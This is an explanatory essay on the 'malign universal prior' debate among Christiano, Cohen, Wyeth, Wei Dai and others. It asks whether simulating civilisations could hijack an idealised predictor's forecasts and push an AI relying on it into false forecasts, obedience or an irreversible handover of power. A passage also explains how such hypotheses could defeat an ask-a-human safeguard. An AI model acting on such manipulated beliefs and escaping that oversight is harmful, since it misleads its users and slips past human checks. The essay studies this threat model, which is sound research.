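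The inhabitants don't find Turing machines especially natural or meaningful, but they have simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations and know that about 1 in a million uses something equivalent to define a universal prior. So their physics looks like something another civilisation's computer scientists might produce while trying to list all possible programs. This is a clue to their situation but not proof, because a different simple structure could produce the same physics.

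The agents care mostly about their own universe, but some of them also care about the one where somebody may be thinking about them. They decide to use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence it. To use even less on average, they could act with a probability of only 1%. This would lower the weight of the hypothesis in which they act by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

This would make little difference if they started with a large enough lead. In the illustration with s = 60 and a = 40, a lead of about 1,050,000 to 1 would fall to about 10,500 to 1, and the agent hypotheses would still hold over 99.99% of the combined weight. With a lead of only 4 bits, the same choice would put them behind the direct hypothesis. Christiano doubts that they would give up the 7 bits, but uses the figure to show how little an attempt could require.

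Even a tiny fraction of such a civilisation's resources is enormous. Christiano suggests this could amount to a billion billion years of work by people far more sophisticated than we are. The agents simulate histories to learn who uses the prior, what decisions those users face, how they define the prior and how they connect it to their sensors. The agents then sample the users' data, giving more weight to users whose version of the prior makes the agents' universe probable and to decisions the agents most want to influence.

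Finally, they have to get the data into the output. They don't know which output rule applies to them, so they try to satisfy many possible rules. They run high-energy experiments that might make the underlying machine print a bit, build structures so large that a simple rule might detect them, and set up vast numbers of cameras. They may also find that other civilisations are doing the same, and bargain with them early to avoid wasting resources on competition. They never learn whether any bit has reached anyone, so they continue indefinitely.

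## Could agents inside a program control its output?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, accepts that some short programs contain intelligent civilisations and that some of these would want to influence the universal prior, but he doubts that they could. To shape the prior's forecasts, a civilisation would have to make its own program print the right bits, and Cohen argues that it could never find out how.

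### An output that nobody inside can observe

In Cohen's version of the prior, each hypothesis is a Turing machine, and all machines with the same number of internal states have equal weight. At each step, the machine's state and the symbols it reads determine what it writes on its work tapes, how it moves along them, and whether it prints a 0, a 1 or nothing on its output tape. The agents' universe exists on the work tapes. The machine never reads its output tape, so what it prints there cannot affect that universe. Even if a work tape happened to hold an exact copy of the output, the agents would have no evidence of this.

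Their physics doesn't help either, because the output instructions are independent of all the others. Suppose the machine has 10 states, two work tapes and an input tape, and each tape holds only 0s and 1s. It could be reading any of eight combinations of symbols in each state, so it needs an output instruction for each of 80 situations. With three options for each, there are 3^80 (about 1.5 × 10^38) possible sets of output instructions, all equally probable. A physicist in the universe this machine computes who knew every other instruction would still have about 127 bits of uncertainty and, however intelligent, only about a 2^(-127) chance of guessing the whole set. Even if state 7 were central to how galaxies form, the machine would be no more likely to print something in that state than in any other.

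Cohen grants that the inhabitants have one clue, their own existence. They might believe that somebody is running many machines and switching off each one whose output fails to match some real data. Their survival would then suggest that their universe's output has matched so far. The safest policy would be to change nothing, since a deliberately false forecast would get their universe switched off. Cohen expects the people who want their universe to continue to outnumber those who would end it for a small chance of influence elsewhere.

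Christiano replied that users only reason about these machines, so there is no simulation to switch off. He also said that the agents would target output rules that haven't printed anything yet. Cohen didn't accept the point about simulation but set it aside as a tangent.

### The fair comparison

Christiano agrees that the agents can't know their output rule and that any particular guess is probably wrong. But the direct hypothesis has the same problem, because hardly any output rules read a particular camera, and none of the 3^80 sets of instructions would print a camera's recording. A rule like "print a 0 whenever the machine enters state 7" can't follow a memory chip as it moves through space, so a rule that reads the chip needs many additional states.

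Christiano therefore wants to compare two small shares of all the output rules that somebody could add to a universe. One is the share of rules that read a given camera, and the other is the share that read something an advanced civilisation can control. Cohen's point that printing a 1 and printing a 0 are equally likely halves both shares, so it doesn't affect their ratio. Christiano uses made-up numbers to illustrate the comparison. He supposes that 2^(-1000) of all rules read a given camera, while 2^(-600) read data from the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera, which shows how agents could have a tiny chance of success that is still larger than the camera's share.

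The agents can also influence many rules at once. In a Game of Life universe, a hard drive is an arbitrary pattern of cells, and a rule that reads it has to recognise features that matter only because of how somebody designed the drive. The agents could make the same data much easier to read by writing it into the successive values of a single cell. They could also make copies in a vast number of places, using several encodings. Christiano sees two advantages for the camera, though he thinks both are small. It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer other remarkable things, so a rule that looks for an interesting structure is more likely to find it.

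A wrong guess about how the output rule reads their signals wouldn't produce the opposite of the forecast the agents want. Suppose the camera has recorded a string x and they want the next bit to be a 1. They send x followed by 1 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the output rule reads the frequencies the other way round, it prints x with every bit flipped. That output doesn't match the recorded string, so the program is ruled out long before the bit they want to influence. The agents can therefore increase the weight of x followed by 1 relative to x followed by 0, even though they can't increase the total weight of sequences that start with a 1.

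Cohen conceded that some output rules need fewer extra states than others, and that the output is probably simple to describe for someone who knows the agents' world. If the agents write a 1,000-bit string somewhere, they make it slightly more likely that the output contains that string. This answers the strict version of his objection, that the agents can have no deliberate effect on the output. He still thinks their control would be extremely limited and imprecise, while Christiano regards the numbers as overwhelmingly in their favour. Nobody has listed the output rules for even one small universe to settle how much control the agents would have.

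### Would rational agents gamble?

In Christiano's story, agents act on a guess about their output rule, and might act with a probability of only 1% to save resources. Cohen doesn't think rational agents behave this way. If one option is certain to yield 0.9 and another is equally likely to yield 0 or 1, a rational agent takes the first, rather than tossing a coin to guess the outcome of the gamble and acting on that guess. Similarly, agents who give 1% of their concern to another universe won't decide at random, with a probability of 1%, to care only about that universe. Christiano's account adds a few bits to the agent hypothesis to explain each piece of odd behaviour. Cohen objects that these bits end up explaining nearly everything the agents' goals were supposed to explain.

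He also doubts that acting at random saves anything. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes could buy them with 1% probability. This reduces the expected cost to $1, but it reduces the chance of getting the shoes by the same factor.

Christiano answers that influence over a forecast isn't proportional to weight, so agents with much more weight than the direct hypothesis lose little influence by acting only some of the time. If they have 1,000 times its weight and act half the time, they still hold 99.8% of the combined weight. Acting only 1% of the time reduces their share more, especially if they have no lead.

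| Weight of agent hypotheses relative to the direct one, if they always act | Share if they always act | Share if they act with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 1% |
| One thousandth | 0.1% | 0.001% |

In the top row, the agents keep most of their influence while using a hundredth of the resources. In the other two rows, their influence falls almost as fast as the resources they use, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is fair. So Christiano's answer works for agents with a large lead, but the calculation doesn't help show that they have one. The calculation also changes if other civilisations are competing over the same forecast.

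The two men disagreed less about how agents would choose which output rules to try to control. Christiano agreed that agents who understood their situation well would concentrate on the rules they were most likely to control, and wouldn't need to choose at random.

### A rival program without agents

Cohen's strongest objection, which other critics share, is that a program without agents could make the anthropic update in fewer bits. Such a program would take the universal prior, keep only the strings that matter to decision-makers, and print strings in proportion to their remaining weight. No agents would choose its output, so none would betray the user later. This objection doesn't depend on what agents can observe.

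Both programs still have to pick out one camera from all the important data, so their lengths are roughly

agents: bits for agents who control the output and choose to print important data + bits to pick this camera from the important data

direct update: bits to define important data + bits to pick this camera from the important data

The last term is the same in both lines and cancels. The agents can't gain by aiming at fewer cameras, either. If they ignored 99% of the possible cameras, they would save about 7 bits on each remaining one, but they would probably miss ours. If different civilisations chose different cameras, about 1% would choose ours, and specifying one of those civilisations would take the 7 bits again.

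The outcome therefore depends on which program is shorter. Cohen gave the following estimates, with ranges for where his best guess might be after another hour of thought.

| What the bits specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to print important data | 15 | 8–35 |
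| They decide to make a false forecast later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct update** | **30** | **18–100** |

By his best guesses, the direct update is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. He later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which reduced the gap to 51 bits. He counts 5 bits for a false forecast because he thinks only one in 32 of the civilisations that try to control their output would do it to mislead anyone, while the others would be trying to stay in existence.

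Christiano thinks the table makes the direct update look too short compared with the agents. A similar program could search many universes for something that agents can produce on purpose, such as the most frequent pattern or the most energetic event, instead of searching for important decisions. He expects that any definition of importance in code is longer than some rule that leads to a signal from agents. The agents would look for the easiest signal to read, and they still wouldn't need code to define a user or a decision, which is his main reason for thinking that evolved agents are shorter.

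Cohen agreed that a program that searched for signals would save a lot compared with the first three rows of his table. But it would also need instructions for choosing between conflicting signals and turning them into bits. He also warned against assuming that a broader category is simpler to define. For example, "prime numbers" is probably easier to specify than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime belongs to the second group. He tentatively guessed that searching for signals and searching for important data differ by no more than about 8 to 15 bits.

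At that point, a small change in the assumptions reverses the result. Suppose that searching for signals is 15 bits shorter. Cohen's last two rows for the agents add up to 20 bits, which means that only about one civilisation in a million tries to mislead users of the prior, and the agents end up 5 bits behind. If one civilisation in 1,000 tries, the two rows add up to only 10 bits and the agents are 5 bits ahead. Christiano called one in a million surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, and named the agents' motivation as his main uncertainty. Nobody has written either program, so it is still unknown which is shorter.

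### Reasoning about a prior that no agent can compute

The agents also have to work out what users of the prior will do with its forecasts. No computer can calculate the universal prior, which Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists as one of its two well-known problems. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asked how agents inside a computer program could find people who use the prior.

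It seems that either the users' universe allows calculations that no computer can perform, in which case the agents can't simulate it, or the users have a computable approximation of the prior. The agents can study this approximation, but the argument only establishes that their behaviour affects the exact prior. Showing that they can influence the approximation requires a separate argument.

One obstacle is delay. Suppose the agents simulate a universe whose inhabitants use an approximate prior, and this approximation runs the agents' own program as one of its hypotheses. The agents' computers then contain a copy of the agents' universe, several layers down. The copy runs slowly because every layer also computes galaxies that have nothing to do with the forecast. If it runs 1,000 times slower, it is 10 million years old when the agents' universe is 10 billion. The agents can't see in the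 copy which bits the user read in year 10 billion until their own universe is 10 trillion years old, when they can no longer change those bits.

The agents could make predictions without waiting for the simulation. As nostalgebraist notes, they might reasonably guess that an output channel somebody has used once will be used again. But to decide which false forecast would benefit them, they would have to foresee how the user's society would develop over an enormous period. A user with limited time also has a reason to prefer fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe to predict one camera's data is very slow. There may therefore be no prior that the agents can both understand and influence.

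In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist raised another problem, caused by approximation. If the agents could consult the exact prior, it would be the same inside their universe as outside it, and the reasoning would return to the same prior after one step. With approximations, the agents model users who have an approximate prior. That prior contains simulated agents, who model users with a coarser approximation, and so on. The outermost forecast depends on the whole series, and nobody has shown whether the series converges, or to what.

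In nostalgebraist's view, even small approximation errors would probably change the whole answer here, and the errors may not be small, because no computer can come arbitrarily close to the exact prior and know that it has done so. Leaving out a small effect has the same result in some physical problems. For example, the layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, yet a model without it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

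The most persuasive reply is that agents can often influence a process they cannot run. Each of ten experts advising a government can work out which signals officials trust without building a copy of the government, though some will be better at it than others. Another commenter imagined several people who each receive different measurements of a pyramid and know what kinds of measurement the others have. A good geometer can tell which of them will be able to calculate its volume, without simulating anyone's thoughts. The agents might likewise work out which universes are common and what their inhabitants would do. The commenter called this speculative and knew of no proof that it is possible.

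A third analogy comes from chess programs, which have to account for an opponent who is anticipating their moves. A program can play well even if it treats the later moves in its calculation as random, so rough models of the deeper layers can be good enough. Unlike a chess program's designers, who can see whether it wins, the agents would never find out whether their reasoning had worked.

Some of the discussion concerned reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when either definite answer would turn out false. If the agents see a forecast of their own behaviour and do the opposite, the only consistent forecast is a coin toss, and one commenter concluded that any message sent this way would be noise. If they instead do whatever the oracle predicts, many forecasts are consistent and nothing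 determines which one it gives.

A defender of the argument replied that consistency can still convey a lot of information. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle leaves only one bit of uncertainty. The critic conceded that equilibria in ordinary games can narrow down the players' actions even though each player's choice depends on the others'. Neither had a formal model, though both wanted one.

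It may be easier to replace the exact prior with a computable one, in which the user runs every program shorter than some length for a fixed number of steps. If the limits are generous enough, this prior still includes universes with agents. It answers the objection that the set-up is impossible, but only for a user with far more computing power than the agents' universe requires. One commenter who broadly agreed with nostalgebraist preferred to call the scenario confused, because so much depends on how somebody gets access to the prior and how they approximate it.

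### Would the agents bother?

In 2018, X4vier, another pseudonymous writer, raised more practical objections, which the title of the piece, as listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, describes as weak. The agents would have to simulate many kinds of universe to find important uses of the prior, and might have to simulate their own universe to find its output channels. They would gain little influence in return, because they would be competing with similar civilisations that wanted different things.

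Christiano thought the search would be manageable, since only the largest universes need enough computing power for it. The hard case is if exact simulations of history predict much better than rough ones and require a lot of computation. The prior might then be safe when conditioned on real data, but an AI that only reasoned about the prior could still be misled, because it couldn't check whether a simulated history was exact. That part of the objection is disputed. To find output channels, the agents mainly need a simple model of their own physics, and even if 90% of civilisations failed to find one, this would reduce the agents' lead by only about 3 bits.

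Christiano argued that competition would not keep civilisations from manipulating the prior. If few do it, each gets a lot of influence, so others have a reason to join. They stop joining only when the returns are low, and by then manipulators already hold most of the weight. X4vier apparently accepted these answers. They address the objection about competition well, but they don't show that the forecasts would be badly wrong, because civilisations with opposite aims might favour opposite errors. Christiano expects them to compromise on shared goals instead, which he admits is a minority view.

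The discussion of nostalgebraist's question raised another doubt about whether agents would have a motive to manipulate the prior. If everyone lives in some computable universe and uses something like the prior to work out which one, manipulators make the prior less reliable for themselves too, so they would be better off if nobody manipulated it. Manipulation makes sense only if some users are more naive than the manipulators and act on forecasts without asking who might have shaped them. It is an open question whether there are enough such users to justify the effort.

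### Wyeth's list of requirements

Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he finds no obvious logical flaw in it. He considers a version in which a simulating universe runs copies of the predictor's universe and interferes with them at important moments, and he lists what both universes would need. The status given for each requirement below is based on the exchanges above as well as his comments.

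| Requirement | Difficulty or reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The simulating universe has a short program | Published guesses range from 80 to 8,000 bits | Open |
| Intelligent life evolves there, without code that defines intelligence | With such code, it would be simpler to point to the predictor directly | Disputed |
| This happens fairly early | Late times may take many bits to specify, though some have short descriptions | Disputed |
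| Its inhabitants care a lot about influencing other universes | Wyeth suspects that this rests on a philosophical mistake | Open |
| They have the computing power for the simulations | Only the largest universes need it | Answered, if rough simulations are enough |
| They can coordinate with other civilisations that have the same idea | They can't predict one another exactly, but Christiano expects early bargains | Disputed |
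| The predictor's universe is computable and preferably simple | Otherwise the simulators need far more simulations to include it | Open |
| The predictor can reason about the simulating universe | It can probably do so only approximately | Open |

Wei Dai suggested relaxing the first requirement by placing the simulators in a universe with the same laws of physics as the predictor's but a different starting point. The laws would then take the same number of bits in both hypotheses, and the simulators could offset other bits their hypothesis needs by running a trillion copies of the simulation. How much the copies help depends on the output rule. If the rule picks a location at random, it is a trillion times as likely to land on one of a trillion copies as on a single copy, which saves about 40 bits. But if the rule first identifies the group of simulations and then chooses one, specifying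 that choice takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post denied that running a trillion simulations would multiply the weight by a trillion.

Wyeth also argues that the threat should fade. A hypothesis in which simulators interfere at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and it loses its weight if the moment passes normally. Only about 2 million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so in a history of a trillion steps, at most about two steps in a million are that easy to specify. Such moments become rarer over time, and a predictor that keeps seeing nothing unusual should gradually conclude that nobody will interfere. Dai replied that simulators could abandon each copy after interfering and start a new one from the predictor's real history, which would keep their weight from falling. Wyeth answers that each new copy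 still needs a description of the moment when they will interfere. He concedes that the decline would be very slow and that fear of interference could affect decisions for many years. Overall, he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

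## Would such predictions be a mistake or a correct inference?

A forecast of interference is a mistake only if interference is unlikely. If simulators run many copies of the situation in which somebody uses the universal prior, most people in that situation live in a simulation, and the forecast may be right. Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument on these grounds. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he recalls that he regarded the prior as a sound way to reason. If it gave a high probability to simulators who tamper with the data, he thought, people should take those simulators seriously rather than call their influence an attack. A commenter on Xu's post similarly thought the argument showed that reality is malign, rather than the prior, and proposed building agents that can cope with the possibility of living in a simulation.

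### Two universes with the same physics

Wyeth gives the name Predictoria to the universe where somebody uses the prior, and Adversaria to the universe whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria. The simulators copy Predictoria faithfully up to an important decision and interfere just afterwards. This could influence people in Predictoria in two ways. Those who suspect that they are in a simulation might avoid anything the simulators would punish. The simulators also determine what follows each choice in their simulations, which changes the forecasts that people in Predictoria use to make decisions.

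Wei Dai's bit count, which Wyeth quotes in full, assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics, with no random events. Each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The lengths of the shortest programs are then

original: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(location of the planet, given both)

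simulation: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(location of the simulation, given both)

where "given" means that the program already has that information and needs only the extra bits. The laws take the same number of bits in both lines. Adversaria's civilisation, its technology and its plans take none, because they all develop from the starting conditions. Dai sees no reason why the other two terms should be much longer for a simulation than for the original, so each simulation should have roughly the same weight as the original.

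Some invented figures show why the number of simulations then matters.

| Part of the program | Original | One simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Starting conditions | 50 bits | 60 bits |
| Location | 370 bits | 380 bits |
| **Total** | **1,420 bits** | **1,440 bits** |

One simulation has about a millionth of the original's weight, so a trillion simulations of the same length together have about a million times as much weight as the original. This multiplication depends on an output rule that picks its location at random.

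Dai also has to assume that civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often run such simulations. If only one in 1,000 does, this lowers the simulations' weight by 10 bits, while a trillion copies raise it by 40. On these assumptions, the simulations vastly outweigh the original at any moment. People in Predictoria should then predict constant departures from their ordinary physics, perhaps in many directions because different simulators want different things. Dai thinks they would have a strong reason to study how these departures are distributed, instead of assuming that they cancel out.

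A commenter objected that this study could never begin, because the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is compatible with any observation and so gives us no information about what the simulators want. The reply was that the prior favours particular simulators. If only one universe like Adversaria has a short program, the prior predicts its inhabitants' values, though working them out may be hard in practice. If several do, their inhabitants' values may still have something in common.

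### When a forecast of interference would be right

Suppose a trillion and one planets have identical histories so far, and simulators are about to interfere on all but the original. If everyone forecasts interference, the forecast will be right on a trillion planets and wrong on one. The people on the original planet have no evidence that could help them do better. In this case the forecast is a correct inference, even on the planet where it fails.

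If there are no simulators anywhere, the same forecast is an error. The prior gives the same probabilities whether or not simulators exist, because it depends only on the lengths of programs. So whether the forecast is reasonable depends on what the weights mean. A commenter on Xu's post distinguished two readings. Under UDASSA, the weights are the probabilities of having particular experiences. Anyone who accepts this and finds that simulations have most of the weight should conclude that they are probably in one. Other people use the prior because it has good theorems and a good record of prediction. For them, an agent hypothesis is just a program that has fitted the data so far and may stop fitting them at a bad moment.

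Some evidence for simulators would be sound on either reading. A reviewer of Xu's post gave the example of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and whose value no accepted theory explains. Suppose somebody studied which civilisations would arise in simple universes, and found that those civilisations would prefer to simulate universes where the constant has exactly the value we measure. The simulation hypothesis would then explain a fact that its rivals do not, and believing it would be ordinary scientific reasoning. Dai's count contains no evidence of this kind. Its simulations reproduce Predictoria's data exactly, so before any interference the data favour neither hypothesis, and the choice between them depends entirely on their initial weights.

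### How many false alarms are possible?

A predictor that keeps forecasting interference should lose confidence if none occurs. In arguing that easily described moments grow rarer, Wyeth treats all the simulation hypotheses as a single random one, with fixed physics and an unknown moment of interference. Dai proposed restarted simulations to keep the weight of that hypothesis from falling.

The regret bound limits how long this can work. In the example above, the direct hypothesis takes 1,420 bits, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 1,420 bits. If nobody ever interferes, each decision where the predictor gives interference a 50% probability adds one bit to the excess, so there can be at most 1,420 such decisions. If the probability is 1% each time, each decision adds only 0.0145 bits, so there can be about 98,000.

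Restarting the simulations doesn't raise this limit. Before any data arrived, the prior had already assigned weight to the programs that compute the restarted copies, and the total weight of all programs is at most one. If infinitely many decisions each had a batch of copies with the same total weight, the sum would be infinite, so later batches must eventually have less weight. Wyeth is right about the long run, but it may be too distant to matter. A civilisation that makes ten momentous decisions a year could face a 1% probability of interference at each one for almost 10,000 years.

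The simulators can also wait until step 10^100 to interfere. That number has a short description, so a program needs few extra bits to specify the time. The program loses no weight before then, however uneventful the history is.

### The planet that is easier to find

Wyeth changed his mind at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sam Eisenstat and others explained the argument to him differently. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. People know this before they look at any data, but the universal prior gives no extra weight to data that reach a predictor. Wyeth thinks this omission is unreasonable and gives the malign prior argument some credibility.

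The omission affects how the hypotheses compare. He had rejected the argument because the simulators need to specify Predictoria's planet just as the direct hypothesis does. But the anthropic update gives them most of that specification without extra bits. The comparison then depends on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than this saves. Wyeth isn't sure, but he doubts they take many more. Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life that fills its universe, so defining intelligence should take few additional bits once that physics is given, and a definition of intelligence makes Predictoria's planet easier to specify.

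In the earlier formula for the anthropic update, with s = 60 and a = 40, the agent hypotheses outweighed the direct hypothesis by 2^20, or about a million to one. Now suppose that the user, who knows that the data are important, restricts the direct hypothesis to important data as well. This raises the probability it gives the data by a factor of 2^60. The agent hypotheses gain nothing, because the agents had already made the same restriction. The direct hypothesis is then ahead by 2^40, or about a trillion to one. On these numbers, the agents' lead comes entirely from a fact that the user knew and the prior left out, so favoring the agent hypotheses is a mistake by any standard, whether or not simulators exist.

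A commenter on Xu's post made a similar division. The commenter thought it was unfair to penalise the true explanation because its data are hard to locate, when the universe itself isn't complicated. But the agents might gain in another way, if they chose to simulate our universe because they valued something in it, such as life. If this saved more bits than it took to specify the agents, the commenter would count it as an argument that we do live in a simulation, because our universe would be suspiciously well suited to simulators. Dai's trillion copies are an advantage of this second kind. In the example above, they would add about 40 bits to the agents' side and make the two hypotheses roughly equal again, even after the correction.

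After the correction, the remaining argument resembles the ordinary argument that we may be living in a simulation. A post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, by David Matolcsi (2024), describes Christiano's argument in its title as "a special case of a simpler argument". Dai's count uses little of the theory of the universal prior. Someone who had never heard of program length could reach the same conclusion by counting simulated and original planets and giving each equal weight.

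Wyeth compares the part he considers mistaken to an argument for the existence of God. The argument starts from the claim that it seems unlikely that one would be a thinking being and not a rock. Perhaps, it continues, a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself, in which case one should find out what it wants and obey. Most people aren't convinced, because they don't think their being a thinking being is a surprise that needs a creator to explain it. The universal prior, unlike them, makes no allowance for the fact that only a thinking being could ask why it is one.

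### Is the prior's idea of simplicity to blame?

Xu suggested that the problem comes partly from the prior's strange notion of simplicity, which ignores running time. A reviewer of Xu's post disagreed and expected the same problem in any sufficiently powerful "Cartesian" AI, the researchers' term for one whose hypotheses describe its own observations directly.

The reviewer explained this with a story. A being of great intelligence wakes up with no memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world's physics better than the wizards do, but the physics doesn't explain why it woke up as the summoned being and not as anyone or anything else there. It therefore considers which simple universes contain civilisations, and finds that many of those civilisations would want to simulate a world like this one. They would concentrate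 on the summoned being's point of view, because its decisions matter most. The being concludes that it is in one of those simulations and sets out to please the simulators.

The argument applies to any being that prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to estimate what distant civilisations would do, and requires its theory to explain why it has these particular observations. It does not depend on a universal machine. The first two traits are hard to remove from a capable predictor, so the reviewer thinks a robust defence has to remove the third.

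The milkmaid example tests whether the conclusion is a mistake. She could know everything the summoned being knows and still find the simulation hypothesis less convincing than it does, because simulators have little reason to care about her point of view. If the two then disagree about what will happen in the same room tomorrow, it is hard to see how both could be reasoning well from the same evidence. A defender could say that they are answering different questions, because simulators who care only about the summoned being might not simulate the milkmaid's mind at all. The reviewer suspects that agents in the same universe would come to agree if their hypotheses weren't tied to a point of view, but has no proof.

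The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the universe without a bridge rule, the part of an ordinary hypothesis that connects the physics to one agent's observations (the output rule, in the universal prior). The agents in a rival program gain their advantage by specifying this connection in fewer bits. Without a bridge rule, the reviewer argues, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and adding simulators explains nothing about our laws that the true hypothesis doesn't. Some malign hypotheses would remain, but without their enormous lead. A critic agreed that this removes one advantage but thought the agents would still gain by concentrating on influential decisions.

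The size of the remaining lead matters for a practical safeguard, in which an AI stops and asks a person whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. If agent hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, the AI finds almost no disagreement and never asks, so the safeguard works only if the direct hypothesis is at most about 30 bits behind. A theory that leaves some malign hypotheses in place could still be safe to use if it removes most of their lead.

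Others accept that the prior is malign but doubt that it matters, as in Charlie Steiner's 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Wyeth is unsure whether the question is relevant to building safe AI or purely academic.

### Can an agent refuse to be influenced?

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem is more about decision theory than prediction. Simulators would copy an agent's situation only if they expected this to change what the agent does. If the agent will ignore them, they have no reason to run the simulations, and the agent can conclude that it probably isn't in one. Similarly, kidnappers have little reason to target someone known never to pay a ransom.

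The commenter stated this more formally, with A as the agent and M as a civilisation that might simulate it. M is malign with respect to A if, given A's observations, A is more likely to be in M's simulation than in the ordinary world. The commenter argued that if A's policy ignores the simulation, the probability that M is simulating A falls to zero. This argument uses logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if an agent's reasoning had produced a different result. The commenter acknowledged that nobody has formalised these.

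Someone else replied that an agent has to know what situation it is in before it can apply any decision theory, and it learns this from its prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world. The agent may suddenly predict that nearly every action it could take will end in disaster, with no sign of who is responsible. It can't ignore its beliefs on the grounds that somebody has manipulated them, since that is also a belief.

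The refusal seems to work against threats and bribes but not against false forecasts. If the port camera's owner sells shares because the forecast shows a missing ship, the owner isn't knowingly obeying anybody. To resist, the owner would have to know which forecasts to distrust. Never using the prior for important decisions would remove the simulators' motive, but also the reason for having the forecasts. The simulators also respond to how they expect users in general to behave, so one user who refuses gains little if most others comply.

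Another exchange concerned agents that follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by the effects it causes. One participant thought these agents would be fairly safe because they don't bargain with universes they don't believe they are in. A second participant pointed out that the simulators don't need a bargain. If an agent believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it believes obeying has a 99.9% chance of causing a reward, so ordinary causal reasoning recommends obedience.

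The first participant answered that the agent would learn from experience when the promised rewards failed to arrive. A mistaken belief in threats is harder to correct, because an agent that always obeys never discovers whether disobedience would have been punished. The other participant added that even with promises the agent may learn too late, because the simulators could demand something irreversible, such as handing over all power, before the reward is due.

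The reward an agent should require for obeying such a demand depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to be in a simulation. Suppose that obeying loses 10,000 units of value if the agent is in the original universe, and brings a reward if it is in a simulation. An agent that considers the two equally likely should refuse any reward below 10,000 units. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation should accept anything above about 10 units. If the second agent's confidence comes from an error in its prior, a civilisation with a better prior can get it to give up its universe for a thousandth of what that universe is worth. The participant who raised this point thought it would apply to any prior that overestimates the weight of some universe with capable inhabitants, including priors not based on program length. Further data wouldn't correct the error as long as the simulations matched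 the data.

Another proposal, from the discussion of Xu's post, is for the agent to choose actions by their effects on everything it values and use prediction only to work out those effects. The agent could then accept that most of the weight for its own experiences lies in simulations, while caring mainly about consequences elsewhere. But this changes its decisions only if it values universes by something other than how many copies of itself they contain. The proposal also does not predict what the camera will record next.

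### Would an embedded predictor avoid the mistake?

A second reviewer of Xu's post observed that the accuracy theorems guarantee good predictions in every computable world, given enough data. The reviewer argued that malign agents can keep their influence only where the theorems fail, as in a world that reacts to the predictor's output or contains a copy of the predictor, so a good theory of embedded predictors should solve the problem without treating malign agents specially. Someone replied that the agents could limit their false forecasts to important decisions where feedback arrives too late or never, and that the theorems already allow such errors.

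The simplest way to embed an agent is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that does this, called joint AIXI. The paper compares the original AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, so the same program has to predict both.

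This isn't enough for the agent to represent itself as part of the world. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the agent's behaviour exactly. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions of these rewards never converge to the truth. The same lost probability that spoils the prediction of repeated bits causes this failure, and normalisation fixes it for deterministic environments. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of these sequences itself.

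Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of agents that use reflective oracles. Such an agent can belong to its own class of hypotheses, and a computer can approximate at least one of these oracles by endlessly revising its answers, which are correct in the limit. They still consider the reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

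Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. They also construct a new oracle that answers questions of the form "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than 70%?" This probability comes from a mixture over programs that can consult the same oracle. The definition is circular, but they prove that at least one consistent solution exists, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 70%. The resulting predictor converges to accurate forecasts in every universe in its class, including those with agents that use it.

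This removes one of the faults that people describe as a lack of embedding, since the predictor can now appear in its own hypotheses. Wyeth had a different objection to the malign prior, which was that it doesn't take into account that its data come from a place where somebody is making predictions. In the new construction, a program's weight still depends on its length, and the program still has to print the history of one particular agent. If several agents share a universe, the program first computes everybody's actions and observations and then selects those of one agent. This selection takes extra bits, just as picking out a camera does. A program whose inhabitants care only about important predictors could still need fewer of these bits.

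Access to the oracle might reduce that saving. A program that contains no agents but searches for users of the prior needs code to define the prior. If it can consult the prior through the oracle, it may need less code to recognise users, because it could check whose behaviour matches the oracle's answers. That would strengthen Cohen's alternative to the agent hypotheses, though the program would still need bits for the rest of the definition of an important decision.

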